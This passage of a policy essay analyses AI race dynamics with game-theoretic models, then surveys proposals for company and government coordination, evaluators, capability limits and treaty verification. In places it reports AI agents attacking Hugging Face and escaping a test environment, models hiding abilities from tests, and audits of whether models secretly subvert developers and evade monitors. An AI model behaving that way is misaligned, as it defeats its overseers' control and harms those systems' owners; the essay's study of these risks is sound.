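- The winner's advantage, *w*, is how much better it is to win than to come second. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *w*, so at *w* = 1 the loser gets nothing. (The paper uses a capital *W*, which is not the *W* of the LessWrong post.)
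- The cost of catastrophe, *C*, falls on both states. It is measured against a safe win, so a cost of 2 is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how often the weaker state wins.
- The safety level, *s*, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racer that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

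*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).

A state that races while the other pauses gets an advantage in speed, *b* = (1 − *s*)/σ. Let *q* be the probability that a state would lose if both made the same choice, which is 1 − *P* for the leader and *P* for the laggard. If its rival pauses, the state should pause when

*C* ≥ [*w*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − exp(−*b*)) × *q* − 1.

If its rival races, it should pause only when

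*C* ≥ [*sw*/(1 − *s*)] × (exp(*b*) − 1) × *q* − 1.

For two equal states with *w* = 1 and σ = 0.1, *b* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. The first formula gives 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.59, so a mutual pause is stable if a catastrophe is at least 1.59 times as bad as victory is good. The second gives 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1 = 8.86, so if a catastrophe is more than 8.86 times as bad as victory is good, pausing is best whatever the rival does.

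Roussel and colleagues use such thresholds to distinguish four strategic worlds. The table shows the costs at which each occurs in this example, first for equal states and then for a capability gap of 0.2.

| World | What the states do | Equal states | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | *C* below 1.59 | *C* below 1.35 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Never | *C* from 1.35 to 3.56 |
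| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to | *C* from 1.59 to 8.86 | Never |
| Safe harmony | Both pause | *C* above 8.86 | *C* above 3.56 |

With a gap of 0.2 and a cost of 2, the leader does better to pause whatever the laggard does, because it is still the favourite to win. The laggard takes advantage by racing, which raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. If it wins, the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent, so the overall risk is about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both raced.

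A clear lead can also remove the need for trust. If the harm from a catastrophe is set at 5, two equal states might either pause or race, depending on what each expects the other to do. With a gap of 0.2 between them, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard does best to pause too. Like the 2013 model, this result gives some support to the case for a wide lead, but it assumes that the leader fears a catastrophe that much.

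A smaller prize and greater uncertainty both make a pause easier, as the thresholds for equal states show:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | A mutual pause is stable above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does above |
|---|---|---|
| *w* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| *w* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| *w* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

In the formula used by Roussel and colleagues, σ measures how much luck affects the result. They interpret it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but if superintelligence were impossible, nobody would win, and in their formula somebody always does. σ plays the same role as the decisiveness of the race in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, and a σ of 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10.

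Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 per cent risk by judgement, based on surveys of AI researchers. If the risk is 5 per cent instead, a mutual pause between equal states is stable above a cost of 2.93, compared with 1.59 at 15 per cent. The threshold does not rise further because in this model a racer that takes less risk also gains less speed.

### Where the models may mislead

Roussel and colleagues use "pause" for what is in effect a careful race. Two equal states that pause each still have a 50 per cent chance of a safe win, so one of them ends up in control of a superintelligence. A moratorium under which nobody builds is different. Suppose that the present is worth 0.5 to each side, halfway between victory and defeat, and that a state that breaks the moratorium is certain to win the race. Breaking it is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so the moratorium is stable only if *C* is above 2.33.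 If the present is worth only 0.3, because people would be giving up the benefits of superintelligence, *C* must be above 3.67.

The case for the leader pausing alone depends even more on this assumption. In the example with a gap of 0.2 and a cost of 2, a leader that really stopped would let the laggard win and have an expected payoff of −0.3, compared with about 0.45 from racing. The model therefore gives a leader a better reason to race cautiously than to stop racing.

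All these calculations also assume that both sides see the same risk, but Washington and Beijing may disagree about it. In the LessWrong model with *D* nine times *W*, a government that puts the risk at 25 per cent would hold back if it saw at least a one-in-three chance that its rival would too. But a rival that puts the risk at 2 per cent expects to gain 0.8*W* by building alone, so it builds. The worried government can foresee this and builds as well, so a single government that thinks the danger is small can start a race, even if it is wrong.

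The officials and executives who decide may also value the outcomes differently from the people they represent. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that getting superintelligence quickly could let a person live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. An elderly ruler who believed this might accept a risk that a younger citizen would think insane. The post's author replies that few government leaders yet think about AI this way, though the heads of AI companies may.

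Ordinary politics can have a similar effect. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president works to a four-year electoral cycle, which may favour decisions that are bad for the country in the long run. Suppose a president gives full weight to the benefits of winning, which might arrive before the next election, but only half weight to a catastrophe that would come later. If *D* is nine times *W*, the risk at which mutual restraint becomes stable then rises from 10 to about 18 per cent.

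Most of these models have two players, while the real race has at least two governments and several companies. A state with one rival that is 90 per cent likely to hold back can be fairly confident that it will, but if there are ten such rivals deciding independently, the chance that all of them hold back is only 35 per cent. Roussel and colleagues also expect additional states to leave less room for a moratorium, partly because of Armstrong and colleagues' earlier findings about crowded races.

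Governments and companies also affect each other's choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that in most of its games states raced through their companies. Companies also raced each other when governments let them act freely and ignored the risks. A president who wanted to hold back would have to restrain firms that have their own reasons to race, and a rival government might treat those firms' progress as a sign of bad faith. The participants knew they were playing a game, but the pattern is plausible because American companies already compete with one another as well as with China.

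### What would make restraint more attractive

The models suggest changing three things: the size of the prize, the racers' view of the danger and their confidence in one another.

A smaller prize reduces the gain from cheating. If the value of winning falls by half while the loss from a catastrophe stays the same, the LessWrong threshold falls from 10 to about 5 per cent. In the example based on the model of Abraham and colleagues, raising the loser's payoff from 20 to 60 halves the gain from accelerating alone, so a shared loss of just over 10 is enough to create a trust dilemma. Countries could try to make the prize smaller by promising to share the benefits of AI or not to use it to dominate others, but their rivals would have to believe that the winner would keep the promise. The Jakarta Post column suggests another reason to accept a more equal outcome. The only country to use atomic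 bombs in war did so when no other country had them, and nuclear restraint took hold after its monopoly ended. That history makes parity look less frightening, although it doesn't address the risk of losing control of AI.

A shared view of the danger gives each side more reason not to race. Abraham and colleagues stress that the two governments must also know that they agree. A government that privately fears AI but thinks its rival does not will expect the rival to race. Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite the open letter of March 2023 calling for a six-month pause, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries acknowledged catastrophic risks from advanced AI. This shows growing concern, but not how governments would weigh a catastrophe against victory. President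 Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

Assurance about a rival can come from commitments or from verification. Katzke and Futerman have little faith in commitments, because a government that breaks a public promise loses some credibility, but no such penalty is large enough to matter when its survival is at stake. Verification leaves the payoffs unchanged and lets each side see whether the other is holding back. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours mutual restraint and assurance over threats of sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments which fear a rival's decisive advantage have as much reason to seek an agreement as to race, because an agreement could also prevent that advantage.

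Better assurance helps little while the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. In the example with a shared cost of 10, a country that is certain its rival will be careful still gains 10 by accelerating. At a cost of 30, it should be careful if it is at least two-thirds confident that its rival will be too. At a cost of 100, equal to the whole prize, 20 per cent confidence is enough.

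## Proposals for coordination between AI companies

A company may be willing to hold back if its rivals do too, but it needs a way to tell them so and to learn whether they would do the same. OpenAI made an early offer of this kind in its charter of April 2018. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that came close to building AGI first, if that project shared its values and took safety seriously. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

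The promise addresses premise 3, that competition makes a loss of control more likely, because the leader need not hurry once its closest rival has joined it. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is careful enough and whether that rival is about to win. Outsiders could see whether OpenAI had stopped competing, but if it had not, they could not show that it should have. OpenAI would also have to keep the promise just when powerful AI seemed closest, which is when giving up would be hardest.

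There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever applied the clause. Anthropic would be an obvious candidate, since its founders left OpenAI to build a company that put more weight on safety. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race by September 2026. The two companies still compete for the same customers. OpenAI could answer that it is at least as close to AGI as Anthropic is, and nobody has the power to overrule it.

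### Promises that depend on rivals

A conditional pledge lets several companies slow down together, whereas under the charter only one gives way. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes such a scheme. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails these tests, its developer pauses some of its work and tells the others, who pause related work. They study the danger, add precautions and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. In the weakest version, only public pressure makes developers pause. Stronger versions rely on an agreement between the developers, a single auditor for all of them, or a legal duty to pause.

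An agreement to pause based on shared tests directly addresses premise 5, that all would do better by holding back, because each company can expect the others to stop when it does. The tests are the weak point, since a company can avoid a pause by testing less thoroughly, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. A common auditor would help more with lax testing than with models hiding their abilities.

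Some companies already make "if-then" commitments, promising a certain safeguard if a model shows a certain capability. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends these as first drafts that companies should try out and revise often, because mature methods could take decades to develop. Frequent revision is a sensible way to learn about risk, but it does little to reassure a rival, who needs a promise that will still hold next year. Anthropic revised its policy in much this way in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause.

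Conditional promises can fail even when they are sincere. Suppose each of five companies promises to slow down if the other four do, so a single refusal releases the rest. If each promise requires only three others to slow down, four companies can do so without the fifth, but the fifth gains on them. Even if nobody refuses, all five may wait for another to begin, so a workable pledge also needs a starting date.

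### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026), including those of senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The employees wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

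The letter concerns the practical side of premise 5. Companies that want to hold back together need a way to measure progress and detect cheating, and such tools take time to build. Asking for them commits the signers' employers to very little, however, because a company could support their development for years and never use them. OpenAI's statement of support, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, places the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

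Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Sam Altman's comments after the attack fit a trust dilemma at least as well. He said companies might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, which is a reason for a company to prefer a shared slowdown even if it could cheat.

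The signers left open what pacing would mean in practice. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability are created within a jurisdiction. The group's long-term plan puts an international agreement before serious domestic regulation, but the group now thinks it may be better to start with domestic regulation.

### Amodei's three steps

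In September Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, went further than the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for companies to immediately slow improvements to their models' capabilities, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents would do. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

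He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the time. Models then could not deceive or plan well enough to be worth studying for those faults, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in instructive ways, so he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. This is the weak version of premise 2, in which the first builder's chance of keeping control depends on how much time it has.

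Amodei proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

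Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes promises easier to check but does not by itself slow any company down. The second would, but Anthropic cannot take it without its rivals. Altman agreed that the industry had to control the pace of frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan.

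In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". It also described how Amodei expects one company's restraint to spread without any agreement. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and Amodei reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This "race to the top", as he calls it, would answer premise 3 by making competition reward caution, at least for practices that recruits, customers or journalists can see.

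Amodei admits a tension in this plan, since a leading company has more influence over its rivals but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races at once, one towards safer practice and one towards superintelligence. He argues that this is a bad tradeoff if the best practice in the industry is still not good enough. He adds that job candidates may praise a practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

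### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have taken embedded evaluators further than any other part of these proposals. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company equipment and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements, drawing on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

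| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its findings, without a veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports. OpenAI may ask to remove confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. |

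For Apollo's task, six people will use this kind of access over four months to examine four claims: (1) training did not reward models for subverting their developers, (2) strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, (3) models have not attempted it during internal use, and (4) monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. An outsider who can only question a finished model could test the second claim but could barely test the first or third.

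Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can still say that it declined. In thezvi's view, the programme is welcome but falls short of Altman's September pledge of access like an employee's. OpenAI instead presents the programme as fulfilling the White House accord.

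At Anthropic, METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, as a rule, the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. METR's team must keep what it learns secret, even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but they make evaluators less useful for what matters most in a race, which is telling each company whether the other is holding back. METR now works inside both leading companies and would be well placed to do this if they agreed to let it.

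Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison counts against the company. Banks have teams of resident examiners with decades of practice, while six people could spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Bank examiners also work for the state, whereas AI companies choose their own evaluators and can end the arrangement.

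Evaluators' financial ties raise similar doubts. Anthropic pays its first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published a letter opposing such commercial ties. METR takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. These ties show how few qualified people there are, but not that METR's judgement is biased. Its report on the Hugging Face attack was quite critical.

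Evaluators also depend on staff who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC report. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. METR has asked for private interviews with staff as a condition of this kind of work.

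### Limits that apply before the next model

Before an evaluator can report that a company is taking too much risk, somebody must decide how much risk is acceptable. One answer is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI has proposed that safety cases should come before frontier training runs. Altman has also asked developers to agree on how to evaluate frontier models and to challenge one another's safety cases by the time the models are first in use, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

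The timing matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests. A case made before training would cover such tests, which answers premise 2. But it has to describe a system that does not exist yet, so it is partly a forecast. Rivals who read it are good critics because they have a motive to find its faults, but they may also exaggerate those faults to delay a competitor.

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed something easier to measure. Developers would agree on a limit to capability and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. He would base the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the word or piece of a word that actually comes at place *i* in a text of *N* pieces, its perplexity is

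exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that always gives the right piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were guessing at random among four options. A better model that always gives it a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. A developer can track perplexity during training, and an auditor with access to the model could check it in an afternoon.

Perplexity is an imperfect measure of capability. Two models' perplexities are comparable only on the same text, split into tokens the same way, and a developer could lower the figure by training on the test text. More seriously, reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and several of the problems of 2026 arose in reinforcement learning. Pachocki allows for "other measurements", which would have to capture these gains in capability.

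OpenAI's chief scientist wants an industry standard to set the first limit and the milestones for passing it, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he did not say what the limit should be or when it should start, though he thinks AI could be speeding up its own progress as soon as 2027. OpenAI has since published the perplexity of its own models over time, so rivals can see roughly where a first limit would begin to constrain them.

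### The White House accord

Altman suggested that companies could discuss perplexity under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length. Each company must:

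- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they do not break into other systems
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that faults are put right.

The accord addresses premise 2 but doesn't limit the speed of development, so a company could satisfy all four points and keep racing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method, so one company's clean report may mean less than another's.

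Meta signed this text, which gives it an advantage over Amodei's plan. Companies that disagree about slowing down have accepted the same list of precautions and agreed to meet to develop common standards. The text also says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### Meta's objections

Mark Zuckerberg praised the accord but rejected a coordinated slowdown in September and again in October, when Meta released its Muse Wonder model. He thinks companies already have enough reason to be careful. He argues in Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress* that people will not use agents that fail to do what they ask, so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". Meta had delayed a Muse model for several months to work on safety and security.

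This contradicts premise 3. It is right about faults that customers notice, but less convincing about faults that would appear only in a system powerful enough to escape. Zuckerberg's other proposal is more useful. He wants companies to devote most of their computing power to serving users instead of to AI that improves AI. An auditor could measure that share, but the rule would limit the speed of AI progress only loosely. A company that doubles its computing power and cuts the share for research from 60 to 40 per cent still has a third more for research than before.

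Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, sounded more worried in a 22 November post, quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that AI would probably automate AI research. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without constraint, or of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. He called it "lazy" to think that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe. He wrote that avoiding a "handover" of society to AI would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

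So Wang accepts much of premise 2 while running a laboratory whose stated aim is superintelligence. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* observes that he did not say whether Meta was on the default path, and Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) notes that he proposed no specific changes. After critics pointed to his own part in the race, he cited the delay to Muse and Zuckerberg's position on computing power. Zuckerberg had argued that each company's own incentives could be enough, but it is hard to see how if the whole industry has to change course.

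### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

American competition law is an obstacle to the most obvious solution. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts treat a pact between competitors to limit output as one of the clearest violations. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous structures. The Court answered that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful, which is the kind of claim made in Premise 3.

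Antitrust law allows a company to slow down alone, and it usually allows competitors to agree on technical safety standards. Competitors can also legally lobby the government together for rules that would restrict them all, which helps explain why the July letter was addressed to Washington. Amodei describes some useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging" without government support. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act already protects companies that carry out certain voluntary agreements under government sponsorship, but nobody has tested whether an agreement to slow AI development would qualify.

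A lawful agreement would still not bind companies outside it. The hardest to reach are companies that use open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the model for anyone to download. A developer can restrict or withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but not copies that others have downloaded. In Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta's Muse Spark as an 'Appetizer'* (2026), Wang gave this as a reason for keeping Muse Spark closed after it set off internal alerts about biological risks. If open models trail the leaders by six months and do not depend on copying them, a slowdown that delays the leaders by more than six months gives open models the lead. Anthropic says it has never sought to ban open models. It wants a crackdown on the industrial-scale copying of its models' answers, and such a crackdown would lengthen the time by which open models trail.

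Investors are another difficulty. Anthropic sold its shares to the public in November, after reportedly telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. On the day trading began, Amodei promised to base the pace of training and release on the state of safety and human control, even under commercial pressure. A common limit would make this promise easier to keep because shareholders could not move their money to a faster American rival, but they would still have to wait longer for their profits.

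Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but he does not think the leading company should decide how fast everyone may go. The American Conservative calls the plan a cartel that would shut out newcomers by imposing costs only rich companies can bear. That charge better fits a rule that every company may improve by only a set amount each year, since such a rule keeps the companies in their present order. Pachocki's kind of limit stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. That should ease fears of a permanent lead, but in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, racers who are nearly equal take the fewest precautions, so the most dangerous time could be when the companies lift the limit.

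### Rules for everyone

Amodei would address most of these obstacles by regulating all the leading American companies, because regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". A company does not break competition law by obeying a statute, and its rivals cannot gain by refusing to cooperate. OpenAI's new monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing its work requires, so a rival with the same computers and no such monitoring could do a fifth more work. Requiring every company to take on the same burden would remove that advantage.

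In November Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most capable models. He treats these as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state laws.

Existing law requires far less than this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. This spreads the disadvantages of openness more evenly and lets each company see what its rivals claim to be doing, but it does not require anyone to slow down. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about eleven minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its May rate.

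A law must also define whom it covers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating large developers rather than individual models, much as the United States regulates banks and insurers. A definition based on the computing power used in training may soon be out of date, because a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power it uses when running. Rules for large companies would also cover internal use, where the worst incidents of 2026 began, and would spare the newcomers whom The American Conservative wants to protect. However, a small company with a cheap new method might escape the rules until it had grown.

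Such a law became more likely in November, when Democrats won control of Congress, but Trump opposes broad restrictions. Some legislators want much stricter limits than the companies do. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, Common Dreams reports. Amodei thinks a pause would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. An American speed limit would not bind Chinese developers, and the more it slowed the leading companies, the more its survival in Congress would depend on what China did.

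## Proposals for coordination between governments

A slowdown that also covers Chinese developers needs some understanding between governments. The proposals fall into four groups, each meant to change a different consideration that leads governments to race.

| Design | How it works | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Governments ban superintelligence and inspect one another | Each side's confidence that the other is holding back |
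| Deterrence by sabotage | Each side threatens to wreck any project that could bring dominance | The payoff for racing alone |
| Joint project | Governments build the most advanced AI together and ban it elsewhere | The gap between winning and losing |
| Steps one state takes alone | A government slows down, pays for safety research or prepares to survive a rival's success | Its own risk, and how much it fears coming second |

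### A moratorium

The best-known call for a moratorium is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The signers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Such different people could agree on the statement partly because it is only about thirty words long and leaves out how anyone would enforce the ban.

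A month later, Scher and colleagues (2025) at MIRI supplied the missing detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and let inspectors monitor them. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, a leading model when it was released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is 20 times the proposed limit. People could keep using existing models that are safe.

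Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The number is so low because a larger hidden cluster could quickly reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 16 chips would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴, while a thousand chips would reach 10²⁴ in a month.

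A fixed ceiling on computing power becomes less effective as training methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run at the treaty's ceiling in three years would match a run today that used 23 times as much computing power, slightly more than GPT-4 needed. The draft treaty therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. This would slow the improvement in methods, but research is much harder to police than chips.

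*A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2024) proposes preventing superintelligence from being built for at least 20 years. It would require licences for large training runs and ban particular abilities, such as improving other AI systems or breaking out of a test environment. OpenAI's agents broke out of one in July 2026, so the company would have breached this rule through an accident in an internal test.

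The MIRI draft lets inspectors visit suspicious sites at short notice. Its penalties range from measures such as sanctions to cyberattacks or military strikes on a country's AI facilities. A moratorium would therefore ultimately rely on the same weapons as deterrence by sabotage, though its signatories would at least have agreed beforehand on what was prohibited and how to identify violations. Threatening a nuclear-armed country that refused to sign would still carry the usual risk of war.

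Aschenbrenner objects that any such treaty is fanciful, because each side would expect the other to cheat. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist. They claim only that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, and that further progress in AI could make it less so.

Another objection is that a temporary ban on superintelligence could become permanent, because scientists may never agree that superintelligence is safe if nobody is allowed to build it. Supporters can answer that research on smaller systems would continue, but Yudkowsky and Soares believe such research cannot show how a system able to overpower its makers will behave. People who share their view should expect a very long moratorium and count the lost benefits of AI, including new medicines, among its disadvantages.

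### What inspectors could check

Verification gives a country that cheats less time to get ahead. In the repeated game of Abraham and colleagues, a country gained 20 by accelerating alone if AGI arrived before its rival responded, and both countries lost 10 if they raced. Suppose that AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving within a year of a country starting to cheat, with the same risk each month. If the rival takes the full year to notice, the expected gain from cheating is 16, which exceeds the loss of 10 from racing, and the agreement fails. If inspectors notice after three months, the chance that AGI has already arrived is about 33 per cent. The expected gain falls to 6.6, and both countries do better to comply.

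Advanced AI chips are a good thing to count because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. Chips that have already left the factory are harder to trace. If a country owned five million chips and lost track of 1 per cent, the missing 50,000 could reach the MIRI ceiling in about 14 hours.

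Those 50,000 chips would be hard to hide, however. With cooling, each uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so together they would need about 70 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellite images can show the cooling equipment and power lines. Physical signs like these reliably reveal large projects but hardly ever small ones, because a group of 16 chips uses little more than 20 kilowatts and could sit unnoticed in an ordinary office.

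In a declared data centre, inspectors know where the chips are but not what they are computing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a log of the whole run. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the run to verify the log. They would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If 1 per cent of the chips in a data centre were secretly training a forbidden model, a random check of 300 would find at least one of them 95 per cent of the time. The method fails if the developer can falsify the records or leave chips undeclared.

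People are another source of evidence, since a large project employs many engineers and any of them might talk to an inspector or a journalist. New algorithms are the hardest to detect, because a few researchers can develop one on a small number of chips and carry it in their heads.

The Oxford study *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concludes that governments could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology, provided they prepare. They could use satellites and visits to confirm the size of declared data centres almost immediately, but would need longer to be able to check what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. Engineers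 have yet to build many of these tools or test them against someone determined to cheat. If governments don't fund this work until they want a treaty, the treaty may be delayed.

### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

Katzke and Futerman think verification could succeed because a superintelligence project would be "highly distinguishable from civilian AI applications" and separate from the rest of the economy. They say arms control has worked under these conditions. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe similarly argued in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that inspectors need little access if they can easily tell a weapon from a civilian product. If the two look alike and the civilian product is everywhere, checking for the weapon exposes much of the economy to a rival.

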